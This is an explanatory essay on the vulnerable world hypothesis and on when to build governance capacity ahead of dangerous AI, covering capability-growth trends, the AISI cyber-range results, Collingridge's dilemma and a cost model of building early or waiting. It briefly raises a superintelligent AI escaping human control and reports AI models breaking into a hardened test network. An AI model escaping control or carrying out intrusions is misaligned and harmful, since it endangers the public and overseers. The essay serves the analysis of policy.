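# Building governance capacity before a dangerous AI capability arrives

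## The vulnerable world hypothesis and what governance capacity means

Governance capacity is a society's standing ability to detect a danger, decide on a response and carry it out. Examples include fire services, drug regulators and treaty organizations with their own inspectors. For most dangers, a society can wait until after the first accidents to build this capacity, because those accidents do limited harm. The case for building some of it before the danger exists draws heavily on *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), a paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford. Bostrom hypothesizes that some technologies would devastate the civilization that invents them unless institutions much stronger than today's prevented it.

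### The urn and the easy bomb

Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn, with no way to put a ball back. White balls are beneficial technologies, grey balls do moderate harm or mix harm with benefit, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has drawn many white balls and some grey ones. It has not drawn a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

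The picture is crude because it makes the colour of every ball a complete surprise. Bostrom concedes this and suggests imagining balls whose texture gives some clue to their colour. The astronomer Milan Ćirković, in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, wants to go further by mapping the space of possible technologies in advance, so that people could identify the black balls and avoid drawing them.

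The main illustration in Bostrom's paper begins in September 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard read that Ernest Rutherford had dismissed the idea of useful energy from nuclear reactions as "moonshine". Annoyed, Szilard went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. A bomb turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, both very hard to produce. Bostrom then imagines that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery had been enough.

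In Bostrom's scenario, Szilard cannot persuade other physicists to keep the discovery secret without revealing it to them. If he convinces the American government of the danger, it can close the physics departments, but the closures will prompt clever students to guess the reason, and scientists abroad will make the same discovery. Confiscating the materials is hopeless because they are everywhere. Bostrom expects that after a few cities are destroyed, the public will support nearly any measure, including police raids on homes, paid informants, and execution on the spot for possessing banned materials. He calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

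The real world avoided this history mainly because of a fact of physics, the scarcity of fissile material. Treaties and export controls have helped since, but they too have relied on that scarcity.

### The hypothesis in exact terms

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point yield capabilities that make "the devastation of civilization extremely likely", unless civilization sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. He defines devastation, which can fall short of extinction, as the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. The two world wars and the Spanish flu together killed less than half that share of the population.

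The semi-anarchic default condition is roughly the world as it is now. It has three features:

1. Limited capacity for preventive policing. No state can watch and intercept people so reliably that an individual or small group finds it virtually impossible to break the law, even where more than 99 per cent of the population strongly opposes the act.
2. Limited capacity for global governance. States have no reliable way of solving coordination problems among themselves, least of all where vital security interests are at stake.
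3. Diverse motivations. Many people and states pursue money, power, status or comfort, and a few actors, whom Bostrom names "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at high cost to themselves.

"Anarchic" here refers to individuals as well as states. Every well-run country forbids murder, but murders still happen in all of them, which is tolerable while one murderer can kill only a few people.

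Bostrom sorts the possible vulnerabilities into four types.

| Type | How devastation comes about | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that the few people who want it can cause it | Easy nukes |
| 2a | Powerful actors can devastate civilization and have incentives to do so | "Safe first strike": missile submarines become easy to track, so the side that fires first escapes retaliation |
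| 2b | A great many actors each gain from a slightly damaging act, and the damage adds up | A climate several times more sensitive to carbon dioxide than the real one |
| 0 | A technology carries a hidden risk, and well-meaning people set it off by bad luck | A physics experiment that starts converting ordinary matter into strange matter |

Whether a technology counts as Type 1 depends on both how easy the destruction is to cause and how large it is. If five semi-skilled people need a year to build one small nuclear device, most cities would probably survive, but if they can spend that year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, civilization probably would not last long. Unlike Type 1, Type 2 requires no unusual malice, because ordinary motives such as fear of an enemy's first strike or a wish for cheap fuel are enough.

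### The two capacities

Bostrom first considers several remedies milder than the ones he ends up proposing. Stopping technological development is unrealistic and would itself be a catastrophe, though slowing particular dangerous lines of work can gain time. Secrecy is a stopgap. Changing people's motives does little against Type 1 vulnerabilities, because some weapons need only one willing user. He guesses that halving the apocalyptic residual might cut Type 1 risk by only 5 or 10 per cent. He concludes that a general solution requires two capacities that no society now has.

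Extremely effective preventive policing is a state's ability to stop, with very high reliability, any individual or small group from carrying out a highly illegal act, including people whom no punishment deters. To show what this could involve, Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck, software interprets the feed in real time, and officers step in when something looks suspicious. He calculates that the system would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1 per cent of world GDP in total.

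Strong global governance is the ability to solve the most serious coordination problems between states, even when states have strong reasons to cheat on an agreement or refuse to sign it. Domestic policing cannot replace it. A government with perfect control of its own citizens may still launch a first strike, and the deadliest wars between states have depended on those states' ability to tax and conscript efficiently. Some dangers require both global governance and domestic policing. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, one country that declines to police its own laboratories and citizens puts everyone else at risk.

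These requirements are narrower than they first appear. The policing only has to suppress acts that almost everybody wants suppressed, and the global institution only has to solve problems that would be devastating if left unsolved. The hypothesis has little to do with good government in general, and it does not require legitimacy. A single superpower would suffice if it were dominant enough to impose emergency measures on the rest of the world.

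Bostrom also does not recommend the two capacities outright. He offers "no judgment about the overall balance" of the arguments for and against them, and he admits to saying almost nothing about the downsides, which he thinks people already know well. Surveillance could protect despots from rebellion. If a bad ideology captured a world government, no rival would remain to show people an alternative. Ćirković adds that surveillance that drifts towards totalitarianism might radicalize more people and so enlarge the group it is meant to stop. His main illustration is a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so this is a conjecture, though not an unreasonable one.

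### What governance capacity consists of

Bostrom suggests that one might begin with partial protection in the fields where black balls seem most likely, for instance by tracking key materials and equipment in biology. Building such protection requires a more detailed list of components than "policing" and "global governance". Five are enough for most purposes: detection, legal authority, technical means, trained staff and agreement between states.

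Fire is a good example. Michael Nielsen points out in *Which Future?* (2026) that societies deal with fire by changing the surroundings, through materials, building codes, surveillance and institutions, rather than by trying to make matches safe. By 2014 the United States was spending more than $300 billion a year on fire safety. In a town, detection means smoke alarms, an emergency number and inspectors who notice blocked exits. Legal authority lets firefighters break down a door and lets inspectors close a building over its owner's objections. The technical means are engines, hydrants and water pressure, and the trained staff are firefighters who have practised together. Since fires cross boundaries, the town also needs an agreement with its neighbours on who sends help and on using hoses that fit each other's hydrants. Between countries, that agreement becomes a treaty, which is usually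 the hardest part to get.

One part of governance capacity rarely makes up for the lack of another. A fire alarm without a fire crew warns people but doesn't put out the fire. Bostrom likewise observes that risk assessment lowers a risk only if it leads to some further countermeasure.

American controls on dangerous pathogens are an example of partial governance capacity. Access control in bioscience has become more important since the anthrax letters of 2001. Institutions that handle these pathogens must now assess the employees who will have access to them, and federal agencies also vet those employees. The legal authority and the people to exercise it are therefore in place, but Bostrom identifies two gaps. Without global coordination, a bad actor can look for a country with laxer rules. The controls also focus on physical samples, although the danger lies increasingly in information and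 technology, so detection is partly misdirected.

A state can also have a capacity without using it, just as a town still has a fire brigade when there are no fires. A state could build the means to halt a class of experiments and never issue the order. Bostrom allows that it could even build surveillance and leave it mostly idle, at some risk of later abuse.

Political will is also separate. It is the readiness of voters and officials to pay for a capacity and accept the powers that come with it. After a terrible fire, a town may want a fire brigade and still not have one, while a town with an excellent brigade may be unwilling to close a popular but unsafe dance hall. A frightening event can create political will within days, but it does not produce engines, crews or a signed agreement with the next town.

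### Where AI comes in

Bostrom's paper discusses AI only briefly. He treats a race to build superintelligent machines as a possible Type 2a vulnerability, because a leading developer might have to choose between launching a system before it is safe and losing the lead to someone more reckless. He also lists AI among the technologies that could bring about a "safe first strike". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes one way this could happen. AI-based intelligence work might make it much easier to find nuclear warheads and missile submarines, and even the impression that a rival could do so might undermine deterrence.

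Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more concerned with something close to Type 1. He asks whether there are "recipes for ruin", technologies cheap and simple enough for small groups to use and destructive enough to kill most of humanity. He expects very capable AI to reduce the expertise needed to find and use them, and he has little confidence in safeguards inside the AI system. He cites a 2023 study in which a group led by the biologist Kevin Esvelt found that a few hundred dollars of further training made an openly released language model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

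The most discussed danger is that a superintelligent system escapes human control and acts against human interests. Nielsen counts this as one instance of the vulnerable world hypothesis, and *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) uses a similar phrase, "state of vulnerability", for a society exposed to it. This danger does not fit neatly into the four types, because the destructive actor is neither a person nor a state, but the race that might produce such a system is plainly Type 2a.

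### Is the hypothesis plausible?

The economist Robin Hanson, in a 2018 blog post also called *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, doubts the common claim that technologies such as guns, germs and computer hacking let ever smaller groups do ever more damage. He had not yet seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of them. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who said in 2012 that a person working alone cannot kill more people than someone could 2,000 years ago. He also quotes the researcher Anders Sandberg, who plotted an index of the lethality of weapons and found no strong trend in the damage that small actors can do. The index rose steeply up to the hydrogen bomb, but an AK-47 and a nuclear weapon were about equally lethal per dollar, and the heavier weapons need large support teams.

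Even if Hanson is right, his point applies only to Type 1, not to first strikes or a worse climate, where the actors are states or whole populations. The best reply within Type 1 is a thought experiment in Nielsen's *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2023). He imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin inert coating. Carbon dioxide smothers ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one, and a chart of fire damage over their history would stay at zero. Then their chemists discover that anyone can set fire to the planet by igniting the magnesium with a little oxygen and an intense spark. The magnesium burns hot enough to break down the carbon dioxide and keep burning with the oxygen this releases.

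Nielsen says he has not done the detailed calculations, but the argument does not depend on them. The trend would look flat before a discovery of this kind, so a flat trend is only weak evidence that no such discovery lies ahead. A long run of harmless draws from the urn should still lower one's estimate of the risk a little. The story shows only that a hidden danger is possible, not that it is probable.

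In his later essay, Nielsen sketches a trend. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous mayhem but could not threaten human survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable fraction of the world's resources. He thinks that in 2026 bioengineering puts world-changing destruction within reach of smaller actors at much lower cost. The argument depends most on this last step, which he asserts rather than measures, so Hanson's request for a data series is still fair.

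Hanson's second worry is harder to answer. Lawyers say that bad cases make bad law, and policy made with very unlikely disasters in mind may go wrong in a similar way, since one can also invent unlikely disasters that stronger governance would cause. Yet he tentatively concludes that improving governance capacity should be a priority, so that people can have the benefits of governance without suffering from its failures.

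Bostrom regards the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He says the strength of the reason to build the two capacities is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. Nielsen would ask how vulnerable the world is instead of whether the hypothesis is true, since vulnerability is a matter of degree and changes with technology and institutions.

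The timing problem arises whenever a serious danger could appear with less warning than it takes to build a response, even if the danger is far below the 15 per cent threshold and these questions remain unsettled. The probability that the hypothesis is true affects how much governance capacity to build. Someone who gives it one chance in twenty has good reason to pay for inspectors, detection tools and a draft treaty, but much less reason to accept that everyone must wear a camera around their neck.

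## The argument that waiting for a visible danger leaves too little time

Bostrom doubts that the world would build strong institutions fast if it waited until a particular danger came into view. Someone who accepts that a devastating technology may lie ahead can still prefer to wait, because such institutions cost money and carry risks of their own. Near the end of his paper, Bostrom compares this plan to letting the world sleep in the belief that it will leap out of bed when the alarm goes off.

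### The premises

His argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Some dangers require a working response soon after they appear.
2. Building the response can take longer than the interval between general recognition of the danger and the moment when the response has to work.
3. The will to build it may not exist before the evidence is clear.
4. So it is unsafe to rely on cooperation that states improvise once the danger is visible.

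To show how little warning there might be, Bostrom imagines that a biology laboratory published a paper last week. Today, a blogger seeking page views posts an explanation of how anybody could use the result to kill on a large scale. The authorities might have only hours or days to respond. Other dangers would leave more time. Even if the climate were far more sensitive to carbon dioxide than it is, emissions would take time to build up, and governments could punish polluters afterwards. The argument therefore applies only to some dangers, but nobody can choose which kind will come next.

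Governance arrangements between states take a long time to build. Somebody has to explain why an arrangement is necessary and answer objections. Then governments have to negotiate the terms, work out the details and set up a body to carry them out. A few holdouts can delay this for decades, and by the time one reluctant country is ready to join, another may have changed its mind. Bostrom thinks the outlook is better for policing within a country, because surveillance technology keeps improving. But even there he expects a reliable system to take many years, in addition to the time needed to win political support.

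His evidence about political will comes from the Cold War. For decades the superpowers and everyone else in the northern hemisphere lived with the possibility that an accident or crisis would end in nuclear annihilation. Both sides accepted that the threat was real. Scrapping all or most of the weapons would have cut the risk substantially and could have saved more than ten trillion dollars. Yet decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

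The danger was visible for over forty years and nobody missed a deadline, so this is not strictly an example of too little time. It shows that a visible danger, long notice and a large financial saving do not together guarantee a response.

### When waiting is safe

Call the build time *B*: the time from the decision to create a governance capacity until it works reliably. Call the notice time *N*: the time from general recognition of the danger until protective measures must be working. Waiting for the danger to become visible is safe only if

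*B* ≤ *N*

This condition is only a minimum, since a capacity that is ready in time can still fail. The formula also leaves out the delay, *D*, between recognizing a danger and deciding to act on it. Including that delay changes the condition to *D* + *B* ≤ *N*. In the Cold War the problem was this delay, which has not yet ended for full nuclear disarmament.

Nobody knows *N* in advance, so a government that waits is betting that *N* will be long enough. If it puts the odds of that at 80 per cent, it accepts a one-in-five chance of being late. *B* depends on the slowest component, which is often a treaty.

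Bostrom adds that notice time, *N*, can be negative. Suppose protective measures must be working by 2030 but most people recognize the danger only in 2032. Then *N* is minus two years, and a crash programme that starts in 2032 would be too late even if it could build the measures instantly.

He gives two reasons why recognition could come so late. One is denial, because people with something to lose can dispute evidence that is indirect or builds up slowly. In 1974 chemists proposed that industrial gases were depleting the ozone layer, and according to an essay on warning shots in the newsletter The Option Space, the chemical industry then lobbied successfully against regulation for ten years. The ozone layer could survive that delay, but with a process that tolerated less delay, the same dispute might have lasted until after the point of no return.

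The other reason is that a convincing explanation of the danger may itself be dangerous, as Szilard finds in the easy-bomb story. A few officials might know of the danger and act, but a treaty or a new surveillance law usually requires much wider support. Bostrom allows that a dominant superpower could impose a solution faster than many states could agree on one, but he says a world with such a power presumably already has a weak form of global governance.

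### How long institutions take to build

Real build times range from months to decades.

| What people built | Start | Finish | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea convention | Negotiations open, 1973 | Final text, 1982; in force, 1994 | 9 years; 21 years |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | Working group in Geneva, 1980 | Final text, 1992; in force, 1997 | 12 years; 17 years |
| Mine Ban Treaty | Campaign for a fast treaty, October 1996 | Signing, December 1997; in force, March 1999 | 14 months; 29 months |
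| UK AI Security Institute | Release of ChatGPT, November 2022 | Founding, 2023 | 13 months at most |
| One of that institute's cyberattack tests | Start of design | First use, 2026 | 5 months |

The Option Space is the source for the nine-year and fourteen-month figures, and it notes that the Mine Ban Treaty took that long even though its sponsors used an unusually fast form of diplomacy. The institute's founding year and the five-month figure come from The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

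The table includes only negotiations that produced a treaty, so it makes the work look faster than it is. On the other hand, a narrow agreement on reporting AI accidents, for example, ought to take less time than the Law of the Sea convention, which covers fishing, shipping, the seabed and much else. Work also continues after a treaty enters into force. The Chemical Weapons Convention gained an inspectorate in 1997, but states took until 2023 to destroy the last of their declared stockpiles.

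A national institute is quicker to set up because one government can found it alone. The British one opened about a year after ChatGPT brought AI to the attention of most politicians, and it now often tests models before their launch. Testing can detect a danger, but it gives no one the legal authority to stop a release, and it doesn't bind other countries.

### How fast AI capabilities grow

Whether these build times are too long depends on how quickly the danger approaches. The best-known measure of AI progress is the time horizon, described in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, a research non-profit, estimates how long human experts need for each of a large set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs AI systems on the same tasks. A system's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length, measured in expert time, at which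 it should succeed half the time. The system itself usually works several times faster than the expert.

In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set to 228 tasks and recalculated the trend. The horizon had doubled every 196 days since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. These figures are rough, partly because METR had timed humans on only five of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and relied on estimates for the rest. In March it also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

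The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a similar measurement for cyberattack tasks, at 80 per cent reliability. Its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts the doubling time at 4.7 months as of February 2026. Two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, substantially exceeded that trend. AISI also used METR's software results to calculate a doubling time at 80 per cent reliability, and got 4.2 months, or 4 months with Mythos Preview included. Four months is therefore a fair round number for 2026, at least for these kinds of tasks.

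If a capability doubles every *d* months, it grows by a factor of 2^(*B*/*d*) during a build of *B* months. With *d* at 4, a 24-month build spans six doublings, a factor of 64. A 5-month build spans 1.25 doublings, a factor of about 2.4. So if AI systems can manage one-hour tasks when the work begins, they can manage tasks of nearly two and a half hours after five months, and tasks of 64 hours, or eight working days, after two years. Other doubling times give different factors:

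| Doubling time | 5-month build | 14-month build | 24-month build |
|---|---|---|---|
| 196 days (trend since 2019) | 1.7 | 4.5 | 13 |
| 4 months | 2.4 | 11 | 64 |
| 89 days (trend since 2024) | 3.3 | 28 | nearly 300 |

If task length doubled every four months over the nine years of the Law of the Sea negotiations, a one-hour task would grow to one of about 15,000 years. That figure is not credible, so the trend is useless for planning over such a long period.

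AISI spent five months designing, building and securing Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in. The Jakarta Post reports that an AI system solved Zero Energy the first time the institute used it. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on every completed run, and the median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A test that is slightly too hard for current models when design begins can easily be solvable by newer models when it is ready.

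The conditions favoured the attacker because AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human defenders were watching, and a misconfigured router gave the models a better starting position than the designers intended. Peter Haigh of the British government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* against treating the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization.

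### Why task length is not the same as danger

A 64-fold increase in task length does not mean 64 times as much danger. In a 2026 METR note on the limits of the time-horizon method, one of its main developers points out that horizons differ between fields by orders of magnitude. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that require using a computer by sight, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. AI's ability to carry out a plot that requires skilled manual work in a laboratory may therefore lag far behind its ability to carry out one that requires only code.

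Reliability also matters, but how much is needed depends on the task. A bomb-disposal robot that succeeds half the time is useless, but an attacker who can easily try again may accept far worse odds. The harm a capability causes also depends on who has access to the model and how good the defences are. AISI says its trend cannot show when AI will reach a particular threshold, or how well it would perform against defended systems in the real world.

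Still, the arithmetic helps in estimating how much warning a government would have. Suppose that a harmful project would take an expert *k* times as long as the longest tasks that AI systems can now manage, and that length is the only obstacle. If the length of task they can manage doubles every *d* months, the time left is *d* × log₂ *k* months. With a doubling time of four months, a government that needs 24 months to respond has to start when *k* is 64, at which point the systems can handle tasks less than 2 per cent as long as the dangerous one. Most people would think the danger remote at that stage. A government that needs only five months can wait until the systems can handle tasks about 42 per cent as long.

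### Emergencies can shorten the build

The build times in the table come mostly from calm periods, and governments can work much faster when they are frightened. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, they concluded two conventions on nuclear accidents within five months. But The Option Space attributes that speed largely to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which had been set up decades earlier and already had both Cold War blocs as members, along with its own technical experts and treaty drafters. The essay estimates that states would probably have needed years without the agency.

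For cyber defence, much of that earlier work exists too. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Haigh as saying that the tools and standards for resisting AI-powered attacks are already available and only the urgency is new. His advice includes fixing weaknesses within hours instead of days, taking old systems offline if nobody can monitor them, and practising responding to an attack. Cyber defence is the most favourable case for waiting, because each organization can start at once without a treaty. But thousands of organizations have to do the work, and the slow ones stay exposed.

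An emergency can produce money and votes quickly, but it is less able to produce skills and trust. AISI needed five months for one test, even though it already had staff, government backing and help from an American security company. A team verifying an AI agreement between rivals would need methods that both sides trust, and those are harder to agree on when the rivals fear each other.

### Greater danger may bring greater will

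President Kennedy thought afterwards that the Cuban missile crisis had had between a one-in-three and a one-in-two chance of ending in nuclear war. Within a year, the crisis led to a hotline between Washington and Moscow and a partial ban on nuclear tests, but the world's stock of warheads kept growing, to a peak of about 70,000. An optimist can reply that the Cold War risk was not great enough, and that a greater one would have brought governments to agree. Bostrom calls this "rather shaky ground on which to rest the fate of civilization", and given Kennedy's estimate, it is hard to see how much more danger a leader could need.

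A greater danger can also make agreement harder. In the "safe first strike" case, each side has more reason to fear the other and to cheat on any treaty.

A better objection to the example is that many people did not see the weapons only as a danger. Scholars such as Kenneth Waltz and John Mueller hold that nuclear war was always very unlikely, and governments kept their arsenals partly because they believed the weapons deterred attack. If so, the superpowers failed to disarm because they did not want to, and their failure is weak evidence about how governments would handle a danger that everyone wants to be rid of. Bostrom concedes in a note that the Montreal Protocol of 1987 dealt successfully with ozone depletion. The Option Space adds that by then the chemical company DuPont had found profitable substitutes for the harmful gases.

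Political will seems to depend on what the remedy would require people to give up, as well as on the size of the danger. AI looks more like nuclear weapons than like refrigerants in this respect, since the capabilities that worry people also bring profit and military advantage. But states concluded the Antarctic Treaty and the Outer Space Treaty before any major disaster, which gives some support to those who expect leaders to act on AI without one. It is therefore correct that political will may not come early, but wrong to claim that it never does.

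### Gradual progress may give notice

The most hopeful reply is that AI improves step by step, so governments will see weaker versions of a dangerous capability first and can start building governance capacity then. METR found that an exponential curve fitted its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than the alternatives it tried, and such a regular trend gives governments some warning.

The writer Ramez Naam thinks there is even more time than the trend implies. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI. From June to October 2026, the length of real tasks that AI could handle inside OpenAI with 80 per cent reliability grew far more slowly than extrapolations of METR's chart would predict. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, where success is harder to define than in an automatically scored test.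 METR also finds that AI agents do worse on messy tasks.

If Naam is right, notice time is longer for dangers that depend on AI doing long research projects. The point applies less well to cyberattacks. An intruder either obtains the administrator's password or does not, so a break-in is more like an automatically scored test than most office work is.

Other evidence suggests that the time between warning and danger is shrinking. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) describes METR's review of internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, from August to October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed around 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence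 that METR considered most useful, so readers have to take much of this on trust.

The measured rate of progress can change faster than a plan can. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the doubling time for cyber tasks was 8 months, which implies three doublings, or a factor of 8, during a 24-month build. Three months later it estimated 4.7 months, which implies a factor of about 34 over the same build. Computer Weekly's *AI-powered cyber attacks may be just months away, warn Five Eyes* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the cyber security agencies of Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date in "months, not years".

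Models can also improve smoothly on average yet suddenly succeed at a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol never solved Zero Energy, but its successors solved it on every completed run. An update to an existing product can be enough to produce such a jump. AISI received an updated version of Claude Mythos Preview that completed a simulated attack no model had completed before.

Gradual progress gives warning only if someone can measure it, and the existing measurements are becoming less reliable. METR considers its own time-horizon estimates above 16 hours unreliable because it has too few tasks that are long enough, and it does not measure every major model. Its November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), describes these capabilities in its full title as "getting harder to measure". Forecasts are even less certain. According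 to METR's note on the limits of time horizons, changing one uncertain number in a prominent model moves the arrival of an AI that can automate coding from 2028 to 2050. Counting from December 2026, the earlier date leaves less than the 29 months that the Mine Ban Treaty took to come into force, while the later one leaves enough time to negotiate the Law of the Sea twice.

Notice time starts only when the danger is generally recognized, which takes more than a few specialists with a chart. As long as competent people disagree about how fast AI is improving, governments can choose the estimate that lets them wait. This can have the same effect as denial even if everyone is honest. A government can reasonably put off a five-month test until the evidence is better, but an inspection treaty put off until everyone agrees will probably come too late for any danger that arrives within a few years.

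## Weighing the cost of building early against the value of waiting to learn

Whether or not the danger ever appears, a government that builds governance capacity early spends money and employs skilled people who could be doing other work. If its rules hold back a useful technology, the public also loses the benefits, and the loss can be large. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, pollution from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 people in the United States in 2010, while the projected death toll from Chernobyl is about 4,000. A rule that kept coal plants running by blocking nuclear ones could therefore cause more deaths than the accident it was meant to prevent.

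Early builders may also build the wrong thing, such as pathogen controls that focus on physical samples. Once a design like that has its own budget, staff and legal duties, it is hard to change.

### Collingridge's dilemma

In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge explained why regulators so often face this choice with poor information. A new technology is easy to control, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify controlling it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018), because companies have invested in the technology and people have arranged their lives around it. For example, governments let millions of polluting cars onto the roads before they began to clean them up.

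Bostrom's timing argument relies on the second half of this dilemma, that control is difficult when it comes late. The first half counts against his argument, because governance capacity built before anyone understands the danger may not suit it.

*Social Control of Technological Risks* compares the dilemma with forty years of experience and finds it real but not disabling. Many new technologies do harm in familiar ways. For example, a new factory process may emit a pollutant that regulators already understand, because new technologies still use the same chemical elements. Nuclear power and aviation are harder to regulate because serious accidents are rare and have complicated causes, but their operators are competent and fairly few, and can build in several layers of protection. Regulators have struggled most with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with harms that depend on how people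 react to a technology, and with broad, poorly defined capabilities.

AI plausibly has all these three features. But some of its dangers are more familiar. An AI system that breaks into a network usually exploits the kinds of weakness defenders already know how to fix. According to the article, catching up later counts as success only when the damage is neither sudden nor irreversible.

*Collingridge's dilemma and technoscience* (2010) points out that Collingridge did not treat his dilemma as final. He advised societies to favour decisions that are easy to correct, by keeping several technical options open, choosing designs that tolerate mistakes, and preferring many small units to a few huge ones that depend on specialized infrastructure. The same advice applies to governance. A testing institute can change its tests within months, whereas a treaty with a fixed list of banned systems may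 need every member's consent to change.

### Option value and two kinds of irreversibility

Economists can put a value on the chance to wait and learn. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher did so in a 1974 paper about preserving natural land, and Fisher (1997) restates the idea as a choice over two periods in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*. A landowner can permanently develop a site now, or leave it undeveloped and decide in the second period. At the start of that period, the owner learns what the site is worth in each use.

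Let *B*₀ be the second-period value of the site if it stays wild and *B*₁ its value if developed. The option value of waiting is

E[max(*B*₀, *B*₁)] − max(E[*B*₀], E[*B*₁])

where E means the average over everything that might happen. The first term is the average result for an owner who learns the values before choosing, and the second is the result for an owner who has to choose on averages alone. The difference is never negative.

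Suppose the wild site has no monetary value, and developing it will either gain 10 or lose 10, with equal odds. An owner who must decide today expects zero whether or not they develop. An owner who waits to learn which outcome will occur develops only in the good case, and so expects 5. The option value is therefore 5, and developing today makes sense only if it earns more than 5 in the first period.

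For a dangerous technology, this is an argument for delaying release, since a release that nobody can undo removes the option to wait. But regulation can be hard to undo too. Pindyck (1998), in *Irreversibilities and the Timing of Environmental Policy*, describes two irreversibilities in environmental policy that "work in opposite directions". Lasting damage is a reason to regulate now, while sunk costs, such as a power company's spending on equipment to clean its chimney gases, are a reason to wait until the need for them is clearer.

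In Pindyck's basic model, the harm done by each unit of pollution varies unpredictably over time. Without uncertainty, a government should act once the present value of the harm equals the cost of stopping it. Uncertainty multiplies that threshold by γ/(γ − 1), where γ is a number above 1 that falls as uncertainty grows. With a discount rate of 4 per cent, and harm that has no trend but fluctuates by about 20 per cent a year, γ is 2, so the government should wait until the present value of the harm is twice the cost. Charles Sims, an economist at the University of Tennessee, writes that sunk costs and political inflexibility often matter more than irreversible damage.

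These results favour waiting more than one might expect. However, harm changes smoothly in Pindyck's basic model, so a government that waits never suffers a sudden, total loss. A danger that may arrive suddenly needs a different model.

### A model of building now or waiting

Suppose building a capacity now costs *c* and prevents the disaster. If the government waits, the danger appears with probability *p*. There is then a probability *q* that enough time remains to build the capacity, again at cost *c*. If there is not enough time, society loses *L*. In the earlier notation for build time and notice time, *q* is the probability that *D* + *B* ≤ *N*.

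The expected cost of waiting is *p*[*qc* + (1 − *q*)*L*]. The government should build now if *c* is smaller than that, which rearranges to

*c*(1 − *pq*) < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

Deciding when to build governance capacity means comparing the expected saving from waiting with the expected loss from being late. The saving is substantial because a government that waits will often never have to build at all.

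Take *p* = 0.1, *q* = 0.7 and *c* = 1. The condition becomes 0.93 < 0.03*L*, so building now is worthwhile if the disaster would cost more than 31 times as much as the capacity. This is true even though there is a 90 per cent chance that the danger never appears. Other values give other break-even points:

| Chance that time remains (*q*) | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 991 | 91 | 11 |
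| 0.7 | 331 | 31 | 4.3 |
| 0.3 | 142 | 14 | 2.4 |

Even the largest of these break-even values is low compared with the scale of the disasters that concern Bostrom. If world GDP fell by half for ten years, the loss would equal about five years of world output. At a break-even of 991, preventing that loss would justify spending about half a per cent of one year's world output. So money is unlikely to be the main obstacle.

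Regulatory mistakes and abuse are more serious, because they raise the true value of *c*. If they double it, the break-even *L* doubles as well, to 62. That assumes a late build would suffer from them equally, but an early one probably suffers more because its designers know less. Let *m* be the extra expected harm from building early. The condition is then

*c*(1 − *pq*) + *m* < *p*(1 − *q*)*L*

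A small chance of serious abuse can matter far more than the budget. In the example, each unit of *m* raises the break-even point by about 33. A surveillance power with a 1 per cent chance of an abuse that does 500 units of harm has an *m* of 5, which raises the break-even point from 31 to 198.

Another assumption in the model is that a capacity built early will work. Suppose instead that it has only an 80 per cent chance of suiting the danger when it comes. If nobody can correct a bad design, the break-even *L* rises from 31 to 93. If the government can try again once the danger appears, with the usual 70 per cent chance of being in time, the break-even *L* rises only to 39. This difference supports Collingridge's emphasis on whether a decision can be corrected.

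### Adopting a technology slowly while learning about it

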